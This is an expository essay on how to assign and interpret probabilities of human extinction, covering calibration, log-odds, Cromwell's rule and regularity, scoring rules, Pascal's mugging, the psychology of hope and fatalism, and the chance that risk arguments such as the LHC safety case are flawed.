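# Probabilities of human extinction short of zero and one, and how hope and fatalism affect effort

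## The two questions and the terms they need

Human extinction is the end, or near end, of the human population. Researchers study possible causes such as asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and many of them estimate the probability of extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a 1 in 6 chance of an "existential catastrophe" within the next hundred years.

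Numbers like this raise two questions. The first is how a forecaster can assign a probability to an event that nobody can test by repetition, without treating it as impossible or certain. The second is whether telling people that a long-term problem is hopeless, or that they can solve it, changes how much they do about it.

The two questions are linked, because someone certain that humanity will die out, or certain that it will survive, sees nothing for effort to change. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament, makes the related point that if AI risk is completely intractable, it doesn't matter whether it is high or low. An estimate can also change the risk it describes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, note that people who take a threat more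 seriously may work harder against it. They therefore generally read each estimate as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as much as they did when the forecaster made the estimate. On that reading, a high estimate followed by a safe century need not have been a mistake, because the warning may have led people to do more to reduce the risk.

### Why extinction is hard to test

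Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can verify apocalyptic predictions by experiment, "at least not more than once". Even one trial would be useless, because nobody would be left to record the result. Anyone who looks back at history will find no human extinction in it, whether the risk was low all along or their ancestors were lucky. Researchers call this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

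Survival so far is therefore weak evidence, and for small risks it would be weak even without the shadow. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The first estimate gives humanity a 99.2% chance of surviving the next eighty years, and the second gives it a 99.99% chance. If humanity does survive those years, someone who began evenly split between the two estimates should favour the second by only 50.2% to 49.8%, even though the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

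A longer survival record gives a tighter limit on the risk of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, reports a calculation from the survival of the genus Homo that puts the chance of extinction from causes outside human activity below 1 in 870,000 per year. It cites Baum's caution that the figure does not account for how those threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. The record also provides little evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which early humans did not face.

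*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article for The Conversation about Ord's number, uses the example of a rain forecast. When a forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain tomorrow, that day happens only once, and it will either rain or not. But the forecaster makes these predictions all year, so anyone can collect the days that were given a 1 in 6 chance and count how many were wet. If about one in six were, the forecaster has good calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen.

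Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on one day in six, a forecaster who says "1 in 6" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster also needs what the article calls discrimination, the ability to rank the wetter days above the drier ones.

Extinction forecasts can't be checked against a long record of outcomes. Some hazards do have a history to draw on, and asteroids are the best case because the moon preserves a record of impacts. The scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used that record to calculate odds of around 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level impact in the next century. Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 1 in a million, so two careful estimates differ by a factor of 300 even for a hazard with some of the best data. For most other hazards, forecasters have to build their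 reputations on questions that resolve within a few years and hope that the skill carries over. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who design forecasting tournaments, name slow feedback on accuracy as one of the field's basic difficulties.

### Credence, odds and log-odds

Without a series of repeats, the number can't be a frequency, so it is usually read as a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim. As Beard and colleagues describe it, a person starts from a prior belief, revises it as information comes in, and should give others the reasons for it so that they can challenge them. Because evidence is scarce here, the prior belief affects the result much more than it would in ordinary science.

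The article in The Conversation treats such credences as a kind of ranking, in which the order matters but the specific values shouldn't be taken literally. A ranking is too weak for most uses of these credences. Someone dividing a budget between asteroids at 1 in a million and AI at 1 in 10 (Ord's figures) needs to know how far apart the two risks are, as well as which is larger. Ord means his figures to indicate orders of magnitude, so they are imprecise but still show roughly how much the risks differ.

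Percentages are awkward for very small probabilities, so it helps to use odds and log-odds as well. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm can be base 10, which is easier to read, or natural, which is more common in statistics.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) | Log-odds (natural) |
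|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | −4.60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 | −9.21 |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −6.00 | −13.82 |

The step from 50% to 1% looks much larger in percentages than the step from 1% to 1 in 10,000, but the two are about the same length in log-odds. Probabilities above a half mirror those below it, so 1% is at −2.00 and 99% is at +2.00. Log-odds fall towards minus infinity as a probability approaches zero and rise towards plus infinity as it approaches one. A probability of exactly zero or one therefore has no finite place on the scale, which is one starting point for the arguments against ever using those values.

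For the purposes of action, an extreme probability is zero, one, or any value so close to either that no realistic evidence could change what the person holding it does. In the 2022 tournament, for example, 5 of 157 forecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a later analysis of the data.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

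Two forecasters can also disagree because they have rated different events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Humanity could therefore count as extinct with a few thousand people still alive.

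Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the catastrophe threshold. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. Still, a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, mostly because smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Other modellers expect much less smoke. Even in the model he cites, billions survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

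Estimates differ a great deal depending on whether they are for catastrophe or extinction. The organisers' post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median specialist's probabilities by 2100 as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the median superforecaster's as 9% and 1%. A reader who compared the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe with the specialists' 6% for extinction would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were more worried.

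Ord's 1 in 6 is the probability of existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases that count as existential catastrophes even though people survive them: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world. Hadshar calls Ord's definition strictly broader than the tournament's, which is right for most purposes but not in edge cases. A population that fell to 4,000 and then recovered would count as extinct under the tournament's rule, although its long-term potential might still be intact.

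Greaves also observes that humanity will certainly go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down. A probability of extinction therefore means little without a date. The tournament's main figures cover the period up to 2100, and Ord's cover the period up to 2120. People often leave out both the date and the threshold when they quote their "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

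### Fatalism, pessimism, hope and optimism

A doctor treats a patient who she believes has a 90% chance of dying with treatment and a 98% chance without it. She is a pessimist about this patient because she thinks the bad outcome is likely, but she is not a fatalist, because she thinks that what she does makes a difference. A fatalist would give the same figure with or without treatment, and that figure could be low. A colleague who thinks the patient has a 5% chance of dying whatever anyone does is both an optimist and a fatalist.

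Fatalism here means the belief that the outcome does not depend on what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* distinguishes the everyday sense, resignation to something that seems inevitable, from the usual philosophical sense, the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, comes closest to our sense with the view that human choice and action have no influence on future events. He finds this view barely coherent on the face of it. He is probably right if the claim covers all events, but a person can coherently believe it about a single outcome, and sometimes correctly, since nobody can stop a nearby star from exploding, for example.

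The doctor's two figures also show how certainty and fatalism are related. An outsider who doesn't know whether she will treat the patient should put his chance of dying between 90% and 98%, at an average weighted by how likely treatment is. An average of two probabilities can reach 100% only if both are 100%. So anyone who is certain of a bad outcome, but thinks people might or might not act, must believe that action makes no difference. The same is true of certainty about a good outcome. But a fatalist need not be certain of the outcome, since a person can put the probability of extinction at 50% and believe that nothing people do will change it.

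Ancient philosophers knew an argument for giving up: if fate has already settled whether you will recover from an illness, you will recover or die whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate would have settled the doctor's visit too, since the visit brings about the recovery. The same reply applies to forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who puts the probability at 90% has already made some assumption about what people will do, and the figure is no reason for them to stop doing it.

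Hope requires less confidence than optimism. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), to hope for something is to want it and believe it possible, whereas an optimist thinks it more likely than not. One can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting it, so the pessimistic doctor can hope. Many philosophers think the standard account is incomplete. Adrienne Martin imagines two cancer patients who enter the same drug trial with the same wish to live and the same chance of success, below 1%. One hopes and the other despairs, so the probability can't explain the difference.

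Hortal and Kwong (2026), in *Despair is Not Hopelessness*, separate hoping from being hopeful, which adds a positive outlook on one's chances. A job seeker who keeps applying after constant rejections but no longer feels good about her prospects is in despair in their sense. One who still wants work but is convinced that no openings exist for someone like her, and has stopped applying, is hopeless. Despair can therefore coexist with effort, although they add that it may also paralyse. The second job seeker's credence in success need not be zero for her to be hopeless. It only has to drop below the level at which she genuinely believes success attainable. Where that level lies is a psychological question that no formula for odds can settle.

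In public argument, people often conflate these attitudes. In *Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt quotes Noam Chomsky's claim that we can either be pessimistic and give up or be optimistic and take the opportunities that exist. The doctor fits neither description. In a later book, *Hopeful pessimism*, van der Lugt defends people like the doctor. She argues that pessimism has close ties to a tradition of activism, and that we should avoid fatalism rather than pessimism. Whether pessimists work as hard as optimists is a separate, empirical question.

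### Messages, intentions and effort

To find out, researchers typically give people a message and measure what they do next. The framing of a message is the way it presents a fact, as distinct from the probability it states. "A 1 in 6 chance that we fail" and "a 5 in 6 chance that we come through" state the same probability in different frames, while changing 1 in 6 to 1 in 3 changes the probability itself. The data scientist in The Conversation suspects, with no experiment to support the idea, that changing the probability matters too. A 1 in 100 chance might feel small enough to ignore, and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving. Real messages of doom and hope tend to differ in several ways at once. "It is too late" and "we can still fix this" differ in tone, in the probability they imply and in whether they suggest that action works, so if readers of the second do more, it is hard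 to know which difference was responsible.

Effort means time, money or work that people actually spend. An intention is a plan to spend it, and concern about a problem or support for a policy is further still from effort. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. AI got the largest share on both questions, even from the superforecasters, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was only 0.38%. The answers are evidence of their priorities, but the allocations were hypothetical and required them to give up nothing. Participants did put effort into writing forecasts and debating them in teams between June and October, though prizes for good work make it hard to say how much of that effort came from worry about extinction.

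## Formal arguments against probabilities of zero and one

### Why a zero never moves

Someone whose credence in extinction is exactly zero can never raise it, whatever they learn, as long as they revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a person sees some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

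Here P(H) is the prior, the person's credence before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If P(H) is zero, the numerator is zero, and so is the result. If P(H) is one, then P(not H) is zero, so the second term in the denominator disappears and the result is one. The only exception is evidence that the person thought had no chance of occurring, because the fraction is then zero divided by zero and the theorem gives no answer.

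The same theorem is easier to use with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an astronomer gives an asteroid a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth, and further tracking produces measurements that are 500 times more probable if it is on a collision course than if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:999 to 500:999, a probability of about 33%. A second, independent set of measurements of the same strength would raise the probability to 99.6%. A colleague who started at zero would still be at zero after both sets, because zero multiplied by 500 is zero.

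The statistician Dennis Lindley argued for keeping probabilities of zero and one for statements that logic alone makes false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under the rule, any other claim should get at least a little probability, even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If you gave that claim a probability of zero, astronauts who came back with samples of the cheese couldn't change your mind.

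In real life, the colleague would probably change his mind as the asteroid came closer. That would mean either that he had abandoned Bayes' theorem or that his credence was never zero, and by "zero" he meant "too small to bother with".

### How scoring rules treat a forecast of zero

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The two best known are the log score and the Brier score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and lower scores are better, then:

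- the log score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not;
- the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 10⁻¹² |
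| Zero | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the event happens, the last three forecasts get very different log scores, but their Brier scores are all within 0.02 of each other. The log scores for 1% and 1 in a million differ by 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, because the forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000. An insurer who used the lower forecast when the higher one was right would charge a ten-thousandth of the right premium, and would probably find the log score a better measure of the mistake.

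Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, a forecaster with credence q who reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 1% and rounds down to zero adds only q², or 0.0001, to the expected Brier penalty, but the same rounding makes the expected log penalty infinite. This is a practical drawback of the log rule, because one wrong zero gives a forecaster an infinite average penalty, however good their other forecasts were.

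Neither rule gives a person whose credence is truly zero a reason to change it. The infinite penalty depends on an event that he believes has no chance of happening, so he expects no penalty. The scores are therefore a better argument against assigning zero carelessly than against a zero that someone sincerely believes.

### Yudkowsky's two arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, goes further than Lindley. He explains in *Bayes' rule* (2016) that taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 10, the astronomer starts at −3.0, adds 2.7 for her measurements and ends at −0.3. The distance between two credences on this scale is therefore the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other.

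Zero and one lie at minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale, so no finite amount of evidence reaches them. Yudkowsky concludes that they aren't probabilities, much as infinity, which you can never reach by counting, isn't an integer.

The choice of scale can't settle the matter alone. The logarithm of a bank balance also falls to minus infinity as the balance approaches zero, yet a balance can be zero. The argument depends on the fact about evidence, which has an exception. A single observation can take a credence to zero if the hypothesis strictly rules that observation out. Yudkowsky's remarks on arithmetic suggest he would answer that a person can always have misread, misremembered or hallucinated the observation. Even if that answer works, the argument only shows that nobody can reach zero by learning, and leaves open whether somebody could reasonably start there.

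Yudkowsky's proposal also creates a mathematical problem. Ordinary probability theory assumes that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, and he accepts that mathematicians would have to prove many theorems again without that assumption. He points out that a die might land on its edge, so its six faces don't cover every possibility, but "one of the six faces or something else" does. Lindley's exemption for logical truths avoids the problem, and forecasters lose nothing by accepting it.

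In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky argues that even arithmetic statements should not be given a probability of one. On his account, being 99.99% sure of something means claiming that you could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and get about one wrong. He thinks people might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but doubts that they could for ones like "53 is a prime number". At 99.9999%, you would need a million statements, which would take about a year at his rate of one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At 99.9999999999%, you would need a trillion. Yudkowsky says this would take a hundred lifetimes, but at the same rate it would take nearly a million years.

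The test is too strict for the claim that 53 is prime. Any composite number below 64 has a prime factor below 8, so it is enough to try 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 53. Someone who has checked this twice can reasonably be more than 99.99% sure, even if they can't think of 9,999 other statements that are just as secure. In one anecdote about the test, a man agrees to pay $100 if 7 turns out not to be prime, then makes the same promise for 11, 13 and so on, and loses his money when he accepts 51, which is 3 times 17. He made that mistake because he got tired or stopped checking, so it is no reason to doubt that 7 is prime.

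Some sources of confidence pass the test easily. Someone who picks one ticket in each of a million separate lotteries, with a million tickets in each, and says each time that it will lose will be wrong about once. Their confidence comes from a chance process that they understand completely. Confidence that a new technology is safe comes mostly from judgement, and the test is a fair warning about judgement. Yudkowsky noticed an inconsistency in his own views. He would be more alarmed by a device with a known 1 in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as well founded as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He didn't resolve the inconsistency, which arises from the chance that a calculation of risk is itself wrong.

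### The case for regularity

Philosophers use "regularity" for the rule that every possible proposition should get a credence above zero. David Lewis gives the standard defence in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, where he requires regularity of any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences a person would have before any evidence. His reason is partly technical, since he defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B, and that ratio doesn't exist if B has probability zero. But he also thinks regularity is a condition of being reasonable, because a person who broke it "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

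Some philosophers avoid the technical problem by treating conditional probability as basic, so that the probability of A given B can be defined even when B has probability zero. This helps someone who learns that an event they had ruled out has happened, but not the astronomer's colleague. He thought the tracking measurements were unlikely but possible, so the ordinary ratio formula still applies, and his credence in a collision stays at zero.

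Another defence starts from betting. A person with a credence of p in some claim should be willing to buy or sell, for £p, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, points out that a person with a credence of zero may then sell the bet for nothing. She loses £1 if the claim is true and gains nothing if it is false. The usual Dutch book argument, which holds that credences should obey the laws of probability, involves bets that together lose money whatever happens. Here she loses only in circumstances that she is sure will not arise, so the argument has the same weakness as the infinite log score. It still helps illustrate what a credence of zero commits someone to, since a person who gave an asteroid impact a credence of zero would accept a penny to switch off the telescopes that look for asteroids.

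People make mistakes, which is a further reason for regularity. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes the philosopher David Christensen's example of someone who has never made an error in balancing a chequebook but still isn't entitled to be certain that there is no error this time. The argument is broader than Lewis's, because it applies to proofs and sums as well as to matters of fact.

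People who update by Bayes' theorem in the usual way end up with a credence of one in the evidence. The astronomer becomes certain of her measurements, and no later discovery of a fault in the telescope can make her doubt that she recorded them correctly. So people who start out regular stop being regular as soon as they learn anything. This is awkward for Lewis's version, which asks for regularity only at the start. Those who want regularity throughout need another way of updating, such as the one the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, in which evidence raises a credence without taking it to one.

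### Infinite coin tosses

Most objections to regularity come from cases with infinitely many possibilities. Greco uses a fair lottery in which every whole number has a ticket. If each ticket has the same positive chance of winning, however small, the chances of enough tickets add up to more than 100%. At 1 in a billion each, a billion and one tickets are enough. So either the chances are unequal and the lottery is not fair, or each ticket has a chance of zero even though one of them will win. A dart thrown at a line raises the same problem, because it could hit any of infinitely many points.

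Lewis answers by drawing probabilities from the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If each ticket has an infinitesimal chance, no finite number of these chances adds up to more than one.

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that even with infinitesimals, we can't give every possible event a probability above zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss after the first lands heads. For A to happen, the first toss must land heads and B must happen, so P(A) = ½ × P(B). But B is also an endless run of heads and differs from A only in starting a second later, so Williamson thinks they must be equally probable. If so, P(A) is half of itself, which is possible only if P(A) is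 zero, even among the hyperreals. A therefore has a probability of zero even though it could happen.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, denies that the two events are of the same kind. Only one sequence of results, heads on every toss, makes A true. B is true for that sequence and also for a tail followed by heads forever. If every sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, B is twice as probable as A, as the first equation requires, and the contradiction disappears. Howson adds that mathematicians had built consistent models of this kind decades before Williamson wrote.

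This does show that infinitesimal probabilities are consistent, but Howson's account violates most people's expectation that a fair coin's chances don't depend on when they start counting. Williamson also imagined a second coin, whose first toss takes place at the same moment as the first coin's second toss, after which the two run in parallel. On Howson's account, an endless run of heads from that moment is twice as probable for the first coin as for the second, merely because someone had already tossed the first coin once. Ordinary probability theory avoids this difference by giving both events probability zero. Howson accepts the difference because it is infinitesimal, too small for any measurement to reveal.

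The philosopher Alan Hájek, a critic of regularity, describes the dispute as an arms race. Opponents of regularity find a set of possibilities too large for the ordinary numbers, defenders bring in richer numbers, and the opponents look for a larger set. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, thinks the opponents misunderstand the role of numbers in measuring probability, because they fix a number system first and then look for a set of possibilities too large for it. In Hofweber's view, some regular hyperreal-valued measure exists for any set of possibilities, however large. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that turning to hyperreals was a mistake from the start. A list of possible outcomes can also mark the difference between the very unlikely and the impossible. It can include the endless run of heads and leave out a toss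 that lands both heads and tails, even if both have a probability of zero.

None of this is a reason to put the probability of extinction at zero. Either humanity dies out by 2100 or it doesn't, and we can give both outcomes a positive probability using ordinary numbers. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice. He thinks the cases that do come up need only "enough" regularity, which ordinary probability can supply.

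Greco's own objection is more relevant to forecasters because it doesn't depend on infinity. There are too many coherent hypotheses for anyone to keep track of, and exact Bayesian updating becomes unmanageable as their number grows. Greco retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about robots that must fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery and overlooks the bomb on the same wagon. A later model is still listing consequences it can safely ignore when the bomb goes off. Greco suggests that sensible people first choose a small set of possibilities that matter for the problem and then apply probabilities only to those, so the possibilities they leave out get no probability.

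A forecaster who lists the ways humanity might die out does something similar, since nobody can list them all. An "other causes" entry helps, but forecasters still don't know which evidence would support the missing causes. In Greco's view, open-mindedness lies mainly in how people choose the possibilities and in their willingness to choose again. That seems right for human forecasters, and it is compatible with most of what Lindley wanted. Zero is still a bad probability to assign to a hypothesis, such as extinction by 2100, once it is on the list.

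### Why "not zero" does not mean 1%

Regularity excludes only zero and one, so it allows positive probabilities to be arbitrarily small. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 10⁴⁰ obeys Cromwell's rule as fully as one who says 1 in 10. But the first forecaster would need fifteen independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the astronomer's, to put extinction above even odds. For most hazards nobody can expect to collect that much evidence in time, so the estimate is extreme in practice even though it isn't zero.

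Whether a probability is small enough to count as extreme depends on the evidence people can expect to get. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the right winning number 99.9% of the time and otherwise prints a wrong one at random. Before the draw, any given ticket has a 1 in a million chance of winning. If the newspaper then prints that ticket's number, the chance that it won rises to 99.9%, because an error would almost never produce that particular number. A single report is therefore enough to overturn a very small prior. No such report is available for extinction, and continued survival is only weak evidence about small risks.

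People who learn that they should never say zero sometimes say 1% instead. The arguments against zero don't support this, and as a general habit it's incoherent. Two hundred mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of 1%, because the total would be 200%. Someone who gave every possible accident a 1% chance would also think that each trip to the shops had a 1% chance of killing them, which means a 63% chance of dying within a hundred trips. Always saying 1% can also score badly under the log score. On a thousand questions about events that each have a 1 in a million chance, a forecaster who always says 1% can expect a total penalty of about 10, compared with about 0.015 for one who says 1 in a million.

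A forecaster who puts extinction at 1% needs evidence for that figure, as does one who puts it at 1 in a million. "You can't rule it out" is a fair reply to someone who has said zero, but it doesn't answer someone who has said 1 in 100,000 and explained why. The chance that a calculation is wrong can be a good reason to raise the very low estimate it produced, but that argument requires some idea of how often such calculations fail.

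### Pascal's mugging

A very small probability can still matter if the stakes are large enough. The usual way to combine the two is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. Yudkowsky named one case where this goes wrong "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands $10 and says that, if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our universe to kill 10⁵⁰ people. You don't believe him, but you follow Cromwell's rule and give his claim a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is then 10¹⁰, more than the present population of the Earth, so it seems you should pay. If you lower your credence to 1 in 10⁶⁰, he can raise his threat to 10⁷⁰ people, and it is easier for him to name a larger number than for you to justify a smaller credence.

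Assigning the mugger's claim a credence of exactly zero would remove the reason to pay him, but you could then never learn that the claim was true, even if he opened a door in the sky and showed you his powers. The problem comes from combining small positive credences with unlimited stakes, and most proposed solutions keep the credence above zero and change something else.

One proposal is that the probability should fall at least as fast as the stakes rise. This is partly reasonable, since anyone can claim to control 10⁷⁰ lives but hardly anyone could do so. But it isn't clear why the probability should fall fast enough in every case. Another proposal limits how much any outcome can count. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it also means that beyond some number of deaths, further deaths hardly matter, which many people find hard to accept. The simplest policy is to ignore any probability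 below some threshold, but it fails when small risks accumulate. A person who ignores everything below 1 in a million will ignore a daily 1 in 2 million chance of disaster for a century, even though the chance of disaster over that century is 1.8%.

Most published estimates of extinction risk are far higher than the probability that the mugger's threat is real. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and people routinely buy insurance against losses much less likely than 1%. At 1 in 10⁴⁰, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is far below one, so the risk can dominate a decision only if the decision-maker also counts an enormous number of future people. An argument for action that depends on both a tiny probability and a vast future has the same structure as the mugger's threat and deserves the same suspicion.

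One person's contribution is a harder case, because the probability that matters for a decision is how much the action changes the risk. A single donation or a year of work might change it very little, even if the risk itself is 1 in 10. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives in expectation, not counting future people. If the donation were a few thousand dollars, it would be a reasonable use of money, even though the donor could be almost certain that it would make no difference. Judging whether 1 in 10 billion is anywhere near the right figure requires evidence, which the arguments against zero don't provide.

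## Risk calculations and the chance that they are wrong

Suppose a safety report on a new machine puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's own argument is sound. Its writers may have used a wrong theory, left something out of their model or slipped in the arithmetic, and no report can fully allow for its own mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader wants is

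P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). The reader has to estimate the chance of a flaw, P(not A), and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw, P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues try 1 in 1,000 for each. The first term, P(X | A)P(A), is then just under 1 in a billion, and the second, P(X | not A)P(not A), is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

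The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the harder of the two to estimate. If the other numbers stay the same, the answer depends on it almost entirely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The cases in the lower rows are quite possible, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, a student who makes two mistakes in a sum sometimes gets the right answer.

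If a report's estimate of the risk is 30%, a hidden flaw could just as well mean that the estimate is too high as too low. But an estimate below 1 in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so almost any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the overall estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

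### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts already allow for uncertainty about parameters, the numbers that go into a model. An astronomer who doesn't know an asteroid's exact speed can try several speeds and report the range of results. Argument failure includes mistakes that this method would not reveal. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat, and his range of 20 to 40 million years allowed for uncertainty about his inputs. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin's calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about yet.

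Ord and colleagues therefore divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, as Kelvin's was. The theory may be fine but the model built from it may omit something important. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, like the mismatch between metric and imperial units that cost NASA a Mars probe in 1999. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

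With 99% for each, the argument as a whole has a 97% chance of being sound.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in published science, hospitals and spreadsheets. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in one simple calculation, but probably too low for a whole argument.

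These rates are only a rough guide to P(not A). Most of the mistakes in the journal sample were in rounding or transcription, and a safety argument with a wide margin would still hold despite them. But retraction rates leave out errors that nobody noticed. A figure of 1 in 1,000 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten, but nothing in the record supports a figure as low as 1 in a billion.

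### The Large Hadron Collider

The paper's test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN started up in 2008. A smaller American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had already caused alarm in 1999. One fear was that the American collider might produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter with an extra type of quark, which would turn the nuclei it met into strange matter until the whole Earth was converted.

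The usual argument that colliders are safe is that high-energy particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, many with far more energy than any collider can supply. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* says that the universe has already done everything the LHC will do many times over. The simple version of this argument is incomplete, because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed, whereas two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay and do damage.

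For strangelets, physicists filled the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. The products of these collisions would slow down and end up in newly forming stars, and if they were dangerous, they would make stars explode. The physicists used the number of explosions astronomers see to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

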